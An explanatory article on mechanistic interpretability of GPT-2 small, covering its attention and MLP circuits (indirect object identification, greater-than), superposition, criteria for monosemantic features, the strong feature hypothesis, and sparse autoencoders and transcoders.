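# Monosemantic features as units of computation in GPT-2 small circuits

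## GPT-2 small, its circuits and the trouble with neurons and heads

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out, step by step, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of its early work on language used GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in February 2019. The model is tiny beside current systems, but anyone can download the same weights and repeat a measurement. In 2022 and 2023 researchers traced how GPT-2 small carries out a few narrow tasks, and explained them in terms of the model's built-in parts, its attention heads and neurons. Later work rewrote several of these explanations using a different unit, a learned direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), meant to represent a single property of that text. Researchers call a unit monosemantic if it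 responds to one describable property and little else, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

### How the model works

GPT-2 small receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. This sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Twelve layers follow, each with an attention part and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, and every part adds its own vector of 768 numbers to the stream. If x is the stream on entering a layer, h₁ to h₁₂ are the layer's attention heads and m is its MLP, then, leaving out a rescaling step before each part,

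x′ = x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x), and the layer passes on x′ + m(x′).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. It does no processing itself, and the layers affect one another only through it.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, the head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. These comparisons produce a set of weights that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head uses the weights to average the value vectors from those positions, then adds a transformed copy of the average to the residual stream. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head draws information from, while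 the values determine what information it moves. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in total. Researchers label them by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 768 incoming numbers and passes it through a curve that squashes most negative values towards zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales that neuron's own fixed output vector. The layer's output is the sum of the 3,072 scaled vectors.

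After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final stream with a vector for that token. It then converts the scores into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum, each score is also nearly a sum, with one term for each head and MLP. Researchers can therefore use a single component's output to see which tokens' scores it raises, a technique called the logit lens.

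### Circuits, ablation and patching

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a part of this graph that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task. They note that this definition is coarser than the one Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 for vision models, where the nodes were features, or meaningful directions. The later work on GPT-2 small returns to using features as nodes.

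One way to show that a component belongs to a circuit is to ablate it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative. The crudest replacement is zero, but this is arbitrary because later components may depend on the usual level of the output as a constant. Wang and colleagues therefore preferred the average. For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary". Ablating head 9.9 on this prompt means replacing its output with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but three unrelated names. Averaging keeps the information that the output is a name but removes which name it is. If the score of "Mary" then falls relative to "John", the head was contributing to the answer.

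Patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt. Suppose the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1737 to the year 17". To patch MLP 10, researchers run the model on the same prompt with 1701 in place of 1737, save MLP 10's output, and insert it into the run on the original prompt. If MLP 10 normally raises the logits of years after 37, it will now raise those of years after 01, and wrong answers such as "20" will become more likely. Path patching makes the swap only along chosen edges, such as the one from MLP 10 directly to the logits, while MLP 11 still receives the original output. This separates a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through other components.

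### The greater-than circuit

The 1737 prompt comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* by Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023). They chose years that GPT-2 splits into two two-digit tokens, such as 1737 into "17" and "37", so that any two-digit number above 37 is a correct continuation. They scored the model by adding up the probabilities of the later years and subtracting those of the rest. The model averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

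The circuit Hanna and colleagues found starts with seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9. At the last position, these heads attend to the start year, and under the logit lens their output corresponds to "37" itself. MLPs 8 to 11 then turn the start year into a preference for later years. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years above 37 and lower the others, while MLP 11 mainly raises the first fifty or so years after it. MLP 8 works mostly through the other three MLPs. Patching its indirect contributions reduced performance by 39%, while patching its direct contribution reduced it by only 14%. When the researchers fed the 1701 kind of prompt to everything outside the circuit, the score was still 72.7%. When they fed it to the circuit instead, the score fell to −36.6%.

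That is strong evidence about where the computation happens, but how the MLPs do it is less clear. The activations entering them are ordered by start year, like a number line, yet removing the directions that carried this order barely changed the model's answers. The circuit also does not detect when "greater than" is the right relation. Given "The war ended in the year 1737 and started in the year 17", the model runs the same circuit and wrongly favours later years.

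### The indirect object circuit

The Mary and John prompt is an example of the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Wang and colleagues built prompts from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, and the gap may come from different prompts or stricter scoring.

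One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this with the following heads.

| Class | Heads | Role in the Mary and John prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, on the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
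| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the sign of repetition to the last position and steer attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are gone |

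There are 26 of these heads, in seven classes, according to the full text of *Interpretability in the Wild*. The conference abstract gives 28, also in seven classes.

Induction heads also have their own circuit. In text where token B once followed token A, an induction head raises the score of B when A appears again. It can do so because a previous-token head has already written information about A at B's position, and the induction head's query matches that information. In IOI, the same heads instead output a pointer to the position where "John" first appeared, and the S-inhibition heads pass it on.

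The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when every head outside it was ablated. Other checks went less well. Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. A search for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently found gaps as large as 3.09, most of the original logit difference of 3.56. The analysis also did not examine the MLPs, although knocking out all of them after the first layer makes the model fail the task.

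Some of this bulk may have little to do with the task. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari trained a one-layer, two-head model on a symbolic version of IOI, and it reached perfect accuracy. GPT-2 small was instead trained to predict web text in general, so its heads are also used for other predictions.

### Why heads and neurons are awkward units

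One sign of the trouble is already in the IOI paper. By patching the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences, Wang and colleagues found two signals in them: which name occurs twice, and where it first stood. The resulting logit difference came close to

2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal),

where each signal counts as 1 if intact and −1 if inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 if it belongs to an unrelated name. A diagram with one node per head has nowhere to show this. Heads also serve more than one task. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traces part of the IOI circuit to a more general routine for copying an item from a list of candidates.

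Neurons are no better as units in the greater-than circuit. Hanna and colleagues patched each of the 3,072 neurons of MLP 10 in turn and found that most made almost no difference. None of the others computed greater-than, and no single neuron could, because its output vector is fixed. Its activation can only scale one profile of scores over the years, whereas the correct profile changes shape with the start year. The ten most important neurons roughly compute greater-than when their outputs are added together.

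Individual neurons can also be hard to describe. In GPT-2 Medium, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. For GPT-2 small, *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) sorts the text examples that most strongly activate a layer 7 neuron into six clusters, and reports that related but distinct behaviours are common in this model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes some exceptions, such as neurons for single letters, position in the text, negation and plurals. Some apparent polysemanticity is also an artefact of measurement. A neuron active for both the financial and the river "bank" may be tracking the written word, and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that this is usually the case for neurons shared by two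 senses of a word.

### Features as directions, and superposition

If neurons do not line up with the properties that the model represents, something else might. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work from the hypothesis that each property, or feature, corresponds to a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then a sum,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … ,

in which wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. Word embeddings supplied the classic hint: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". A neuron is the special case of a direction that runs along one axis.

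A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. The 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small's 12 MLP layers all write into a single residual stream of this size, and ordinary text surely has more than 768 properties worth tracking. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

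Three features in two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Place their directions at equal angles, like the spokes of a three-pointed star:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, 0.87), w₃ = (−½, −0.87).

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −½, so reading along w₁ gives f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃. The other two readings follow the same pattern. Suppose we then apply a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, to each reading.

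| Features present | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only: (1, 0, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second: (1, 1, 0) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three: (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature on its own is recovered perfectly, because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. Two together are each recovered at half strength, and all three cancel out. Reconstruction quality therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each is present half the time, independently of the others, 57% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. That share drops to about 5% when each is present 5% of the time.

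The alternative is to give two features an axis each and replace the third with its average. If p is the chance that a feature is present, this gives an average squared error of p(1 − p), compared with 1.5p²(1 + p) for the star. The two errors are equal at p = ⅓. At p = 0.5 the star's error is more than twice as large, and at p = 0.05 it is about one-twelfth as large. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained behaved in the same way. When features were dense, the networks represented only the most important ones. As features became sparser, the networks represented more of them, arranged in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes.

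The star also shows how polysemantic neurons could arise. If the two axes are neurons, the first neuron's activation rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, while the second's rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3. Each neuron therefore responds to more than one feature.

However, polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Two features stored along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) make both neurons polysemantic without interfering with each other. For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition by the overlap of feature directions and by whether a decoder can still recover the features, without reference to neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that polysemantic neurons alone cannot establish.

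This difference affects how to search for better units. If the features merely sit at an angle to the neurons, rotating the axes would separate them, but if they overlap, no rotation will, and the search has to allow for more directions than dimensions, as the learned dictionaries in later work do.

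## Deciding what counts as one monosemantic unit

Before researchers can replace heads and neurons with better units, they need a standard for recognising a good one. Every direction in the residual stream responds to something, so a loose standard would accept nearly all of them. Researchers also have to specify what kind of thing the standard applies to, which is difficult because they use "feature" to mean several different things.

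### What "feature" can mean

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that a feature may be: a neuron, a linear direction, an entry in a learned dictionary or a node in a circuit. All of these are parts of the model that a researcher can change to see what happens. But researchers also use "feature" for properties of the input, such as curves, positive sentiment and the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two uses with a distinction from philosophy between the content, which is the property that a model represents, and the vehicle, which is the part of the model that represents it. Which properties GPT-2 small represents is therefore a different question from whether it uses single neurons or other directions to represent them.

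An example from a much smaller model shows how many things can share the name. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of directions by rebuilding each activation vector from a few of them. They applied it to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model, and one of the 4,096 directions it learned responded to Arabic script. "Feature" could then refer to:

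- the property, which is that the text is in Arabic script;
- the direction, which is a list of 512 numbers;
- the latent, which is the dictionary entry, made up of the direction and a rule for computing how active it is;
- the variable, which is a quantity that the model itself computes and uses later on.

Here, a feature is a property that the model represents, and a latent is a candidate feature. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a feature, the vector that encodes it, and the number that gives its strength on an input. A dictionary can lack latents for some features and contain latents that correspond to no variable in the model.

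### Specificity and sensitivity

To count as monosemantic, a unit has to meet two conditions, which Bricken and colleagues check separately. As shares of tokens, they are:

specificity = the share of the unit's active tokens that have the property

sensitivity = the share of the tokens with the property on which the unit is active

In their data, 0.13% of the tokens were in Arabic script, or 1,300 in every million. A unit active on every token would have a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of only 0.13%. A unit active on just ten of those 1,300 Arabic tokens, and on no others, would have a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity below 1%. That unit may detect one Arabic word very well, but "Arabic script" is the wrong description of it. Low specificity therefore suggests that the unit also responds to other things, and low sensitivity suggests that the description is too broad.

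Statistics textbooks define specificity differently, as how often the unit stays inactive on tokens that lack the property. This definition would be far too lenient for rare properties. A unit that was active on all Arabic tokens and on 1% of other tokens would score 99%, even though almost nine in ten of its active tokens would not be Arabic.

The Arabic latent had a specificity of 81%, but in a sample of texts it missed five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"). A different latent was active in exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues cared more about specificity than sensitivity, because polysemantic neurons are typically active on clearly unrelated things. One neuron in their model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

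However, any unit can pass both conditions if the property can be anything at all. That neuron would do well on the property "citation, dialogue, HTTP request or Korean text". A large enough dictionary could also pass. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, repeats an observation by Leo Gao of OpenAI that a wide enough autoencoder could learn one latent for each data point. Each latent would be perfectly specific and sensitive to its own text, but we would learn nothing about the model. The description of the property therefore has to make sense independently of the unit and predict when the unit will be active on new text. Whether it describes one property or several is partly a matter of judgement, as some harder cases show.

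### Hard cases

Suppose a unit is active only on semicolons inside citations, such as the one in "(Vogel 2004; Jones 2011)". The unit is specific to semicolons but not sensitive to them, because most semicolons appear outside citations. It is also specific but not sensitive as a detector of citations. Only for the combination is it both, so it meets the definition of monosemantic, with a conjunction as its one property.

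What the definition leaves open is whether the model treats the combination as one thing. Let s be 1 on a semicolon and 0 otherwise, let c be 1 inside a citation and 0 otherwise, and write the part of the activation that depends on them as

h = s·w₁ + c·w₂ + s·c·w₃.

If w₃ is zero, the model represents semicolons and citations separately, and a latent for the combination is only the dictionary's way of recording both at once. A nonzero w₃ means the model computes something extra when both are present. One can estimate w₃ by taking the average activation with both, subtracting the average with only a semicolon and the average with only a citation, and adding back the average with neither.

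Training can push dictionaries toward such shorthand. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A dictionary with spare capacity could learn nine latents, one for each combination, instead of six. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes an opposing pressure. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save space by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would also need a word for the missing sidewalk, so the words "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better from the start.

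Disjunctions cause the opposite problem, because a convenient name can make several properties look like one. The Arabic latent was active on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script. Naming the latent after the script is justified because the name also predicts activity on other languages written in it. The neuron whose activity most resembled that of the Arabic latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. "Non-English text" would also make this one property, but the name is less convincing. The neuron's largest score increases included both Russian and Korean tokens, although a Korean text rarely continues in Russian. Other units would have to determine which language the text was in, so the model's later computation does not treat the languages as one thing.

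Other properties come in degrees. A film review, for example, can be more or less positive, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists film-review sentiment among the properties with a linear representation in GPT-2 small. Any cut-off for "positive" is arbitrary, and moving it changes both specificity and sensitivity. A better condition is that the unit's activation rises with the degree of the property and does not vary with anything else. Even then, it matters what the activation measures. Interpretability researchers originally hoped that it would be something like intensity or confidence, according to *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry*, from the company Goodfire, but these are different quantities. A middling activation could mean that the review is definitely lukewarm, or that it is glowing but possibly sarcastic.

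A unit may also be monosemantic only when it is strongly active. Of the tokens on which the Arabic latent was barely active, 25% were Arabic, compared with 98% of those where its activation was above 5. Raising the threshold for "active" therefore improves specificity but misses more Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter more. This argument is solid for their one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation, but they concede that they have no conclusive argument for larger models. Some of the apparent errors may come from the test. For example, their rule for recognising DNA sequences missed some that contained spaces or punctuation, which the DNA latent detected.

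### What monosemantic does not imply

Sparsity and monosemanticity don't imply each other, although researchers often find monosemantic units by looking for sparse ones, which are active on few inputs. A unit that marked text as English could be monosemantic and still be active on most of the tokens GPT-2 small processes. Conversely, Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

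They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no two features overlap.

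Being linear does not make a unit monosemantic either, since even polysemantic neurons are directions. A single property may also need more than one direction. Lee and colleagues list the days of the week as a circular representation in GPT-2 small. If the seven days sit at equal angles around a circle with Monday on the horizontal axis, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate, so distinguishing them requires the vertical coordinate too.

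People can also understand a unit that is not monosemantic. The neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, for example, is easy to describe as a list. Smith gives an example of a monosemantic unit that is hard to understand, a variable that counts the repetitions of a loop inside a program. It has one meaning, but it matches nothing in the program's input or output, so only someone who knew what the loop did would recognise it. The position signal in the IOI circuit is similar, because it would be hard to recognise from a list of texts without knowing what the name movers use it for.

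### When a unit is part of the computation

A unit can reliably detect one property without affecting what the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes many studies, mostly between 2016 and 2019, in which researchers trained classifiers to read properties such as syntactic category and sentence length from activations. They found many kinds of information there, but a model doesn't necessarily use all the information its activations contain. To count as a unit of computation, a unit must also have an activation that earlier units produce and that later units or the output depend on.

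GPT-2 small probably doesn't use the number line of start years in the greater-than circuit, since the model answered almost as well without it. But a null result like this could also mean that the model has a backup, as it does for the name movers in the IOI circuit.

Dictionaries are especially prone to this problem because a sparse autoencoder learns from activations alone, so its latents could reflect patterns in the training text that the network never uses. Bricken and colleagues also worried that more powerful dictionary learning methods could recover features that the model itself cannot access. This is possible because, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) argues, representing a feature linearly does not guarantee that the next layer can read it linearly. The three-pointed star in the previous section is a simple example, since no weighted sum of its two coordinates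 recovers one feature without some of the others.

To check the Arabic latent, Bricken and colleagues set it to zero and ran the rest of the model. The predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, while the prediction of a full stop improved. They also held the latent at its highest observed value after the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and what the model wrote next changed in line with their description. These interventions are more informative than looking at which tokens the latent's direction favours, because the direction could favour Arabic tokens too weakly to matter, or the latent might be active only where other units had already ruled those tokens out.

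What a unit responds to can also differ from what the model uses it for. Smith studied how Pythia, a family of small language models, handles relative clauses, and found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But across a broad collection of text, the examples that most strongly activated many of these latents suggested something narrower. He concludes that a unit's meaning depends on how the model uses it and may differ between circuits. If he is right, a label based on a latent's strongest examples is only a first guess about its role in a particular task, such as IOI.

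### The strong feature hypothesis

How much of a network consists of monosemantic units is a separate question from what makes a good unit. Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version holds that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, while the strong version holds that this is true of all or nearly all features. He also describes a monosemanticity assumption, that a person can understand what each of these directions stands for in isolation. If the strong version and this assumption both held, a large enough catalogue of features would describe everything the network computes. Smith considers the weak version well supported but doubts the strong version and the monosemanticity assumption.

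There are reasons to expect features to be directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that much of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, which pass on information along a direction with little distortion. The rescaling step before each part of a transformer also changes an activation's length more than its direction. Researchers have found single directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and have changed models' behaviour by pushing activations along them. The same paper still calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though the version it rejects also requires the directions to be universal and disentangled.

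If features are real parts of a model and not artefacts of the search, different searches should find the same ones. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from a different random starting point and found an Arabic latent there too, whose activations correlated at 0.91 with the original's. They did not take a position on whether models are fundamentally made of features, but took results like this as a sign that features exist beyond individual models.

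Peng and colleagues formalize the idea by assuming that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, that these directions are distinct enough to recover, and that the inputs cover a rich range of combinations. They then prove that no other dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly can use fewer than K directions per input, and that any such dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K for some inputs. From a further theorem, they predict that dictionaries too small to hold all the features will recover the most common ones first.

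They tested the predictions on two large text-embedding models, which turn passages of text into vectors. About 70% of the latents in 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, while the overlap for principal component analysis, a standard alternative, never exceeded 15% and was mostly zero. Narrower latents sometimes replaced a broad one as the dictionary grew, but the broad one reappeared in still larger dictionaries.

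Smith did not have this evidence. In the discussion below his essay on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that strong versions of the hypothesis seem to predict a true set of features that good enough dictionaries would converge on, and that he knew of no sign of this even in toy models. The new results give the prediction some support, though not in GPT-2 small, and agreement between dictionaries does not show that a model uses the latents or that people can understand them. The theorem also assumes that activations are sparse sums of features, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could take so strong a conclusion as a reason to doubt that assumption.

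Representations like the circle of weekdays are direct evidence against the strong version. A defender might reply that researchers looked for the wrong property, and sometimes this is correct. Lee and colleagues recall a GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Classifiers that looked for a direction separating black pieces from white ones were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers tested instead whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. But if defenders may keep changing the property, or widen "direction" to include circles, no observation could refute them. Smith makes this complaint about vague definitions of "feature", and Lee and colleagues consider even the weak version hard to falsify. They propose that each claim name the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the data.

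Smith's case against the monosemanticity assumption begins with the difficulty of defining a simple concept. It is unclear whether "dog" is simple or a compound of breeds, and whether a model should have separate features for "dog" and "greyhound". Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one as the real mechanism, and on this view coarse and fine dictionaries may both be useful. This view is in tension with Peng and colleagues' unique dictionary, although their theory allows broad and narrow features to coexist.

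The deeper objection is that a network may contain knowledge without having a unit that represents it. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A chess program can move knights correctly because of how its parts work together, even if no component represents the rule. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero may choose a move because of a search through hundreds of positions, and the reasons for the choice then exist only in the search as a whole. Smith argues that at some point a network must work without explicit representations. If it recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature", one still has to explain how that feature recognises Arabic.

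One reader replied that existing methods may not be able to distinguish a network that breaks the strong hypothesis from one that satisfies it with features no human can interpret. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that is hard to describe in terms of directions would be strong evidence that a network breaks the hypothesis. Another reader suggested that the MLPs in any transformer are already an example. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, and said researchers had expected whatever did not fit the feature picture to behave like noise. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". He now thinks the regress was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity, and that far fewer researchers hold the view than in 2024.

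The regress is a serious problem for a catalogue of features, because labelling a feature does not explain how the network computes it. It is less of a problem for a circuit, which has to show how earlier units produce a feature and how later units use it. Smith does not think sparse autoencoders need the strong hypothesis to be useful. He argues that the weak version is enough to justify looking for examples of explicit representations, but not to guarantee that a catalogue is complete. Explaining how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" requires enough of that computation to pass through units that researchers can identify, even if much of the rest of the model works differently.

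## Learning a set of candidate units

Nobody has a list of the directions that GPT-2 small uses, so researchers learn candidates from its activations. They run the model on millions of tokens of text, record one kind of activation, and train a second, simpler network on the recordings to learn a dictionary of latents. They have to choose which activation to record, what the second network should predict from it, how many latents to allow, and how many can be active at once.

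### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in an activation vector x and tries to output the same vector after passing it through a layer of latents. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each latent has a row of W_enc, which is the direction it reads, and a bias, which sets how large the reading must be before the latent becomes active. The second line is the decoder. Each latent's activation scales its own column of W_dec, which is the direction it writes. The sum of the scaled columns, plus a constant vector, is the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

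‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers want few latents to be active, but the number of active latents changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They use the sum instead because it changes smoothly.

As an invented example, take the activation x = (3, 4) and an SAE with three latents and no constant vector in the decoder.

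| Latent | Reads | Bias | Reading plus bias | Activation | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only latent 3 is active, so the reconstruction is 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92). The squared error is 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.49, so the total loss is 0.50.

Latents 1 and 2 could have rebuilt x exactly, with activations of 3 and 4, but the penalty would then have been 0.70. If activations like (3, 4) are common, giving them their own latent lowers the loss. The penalty therefore favours latents for patterns that recur in the data, such as semicolons inside citations, whether or not the model processes each pattern as a single unit.

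The penalty also lowers the activations. Latent 3 would need an activation of 5 to rebuild x exactly, but the loss at activation a is (5 − a)² + 0.1a, which is smallest at a = 4.95. In general, a latent working alone falls short by λ/2. At λ = 2 the shortfall would be 1, and a feature present at a strength below 1 would not activate its latent at all. Raising λ makes the dictionary sparser, but it also weakens the latents that remain active.

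Doubling the length of a latent's writing direction and halving its activation halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) prevent this in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping every writing direction at length one.

### Residual stream or attention output

The residual stream is the most general place to train an SAE, because it contains everything the embedding and earlier layers have written. In 2024 Joseph Bloom published a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. It has one SAE per layer for all 12 layers, each with 24,576 latents, or 32 times the width of the stream. According to the release card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, they were trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages.

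These dictionaries can show what information is available at a position, but not which head or MLP put it there. It is also hard to follow a feature from layer to layer, because each SAE numbers its latents separately. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* tries to solve this by training one SAE on the residual streams of all layers of a model. The researchers expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the stream preserves information. Instead, individual latents were often active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer could differ between tokens. The shared dictionary gave latents the same numbering at every layer, but it did not produce signals that persisted across layers.

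For circuits made mostly of attention heads, Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention layers. Each head computes a weighted average of value vectors, which is 64 numbers long. Concatenating a layer's 12 averages gives a vector of 768 numbers, which an output matrix converts into what the layer adds to the residual stream. Their SAEs reconstruct the concatenated vector before it reaches the matrix. They expected to find the same features before and after the matrix because it is a linear map, but only before the matrix does each number still belong to a known head.

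A latent's writing direction d therefore splits into 12 slices, one for each head. The share of latent i that belongs to head k is the length of that head's slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖ + … + ‖dᵢ₁₂‖).

In weight-based head attribution, if the slices for two heads have lengths 0.8 and 0.6 and the rest are zero, the heads' shares are 57% and 43%. Training one SAE per head would have made this calculation unnecessary but would have missed features that several heads write together.

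Kissane and colleagues use the share as a proxy for how strongly a head writes a feature. The output matrix can stretch one head's slice more than another's, so heads with equal shares may not have equal effects on the residual stream. The share also depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt, and a head with a large share may have contributed little on the prompt under study.

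### Transcoders

An SAE can also reconstruct an MLP's neuron activations, as Bricken and colleagues did, or the MLP's output. Either approach gives a list of what the layer represents, but tracing a circuit also requires knowing how earlier latents produced those representations. According to Dunefsky and colleagues, an SAE latent typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

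This is a problem even for a single neuron, because the strength of its link to an earlier latent can depend on the prompt. Suppose the neuron's activation is ReLU(u + v − 1), where u comes from the earlier latent and v from everything else. Raising u from 0 to 1 has no effect when v is 0, but raises the activation by 1 when v is 1.

Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that, on one prompt, activates a later latent on the other side of an MLP. A single prompt does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do. One could average over many prompts, but the average would not show how important the link was on any one of them.

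A transcoder avoids the neurons altogether. It has the same encoder and decoder equations as an SAE, but a different target. If x is the input to the MLP and TC(x) is the transcoder's output, training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Each latent now reads from the MLP's input and writes to the MLP's output. The transcoder is itself an MLP, with 24,576 latents in place of 3,072 neurons for GPT-2 small, and only a few latents are active at a time. A latent's output is added to the input of a later latent's encoder, before the later latent's ReLU. Aside from the model's rescaling steps, the earlier latent's direct contribution to that encoder is therefore its activation, which changes with the prompt, times a fixed number computed from the transcoders' weights.

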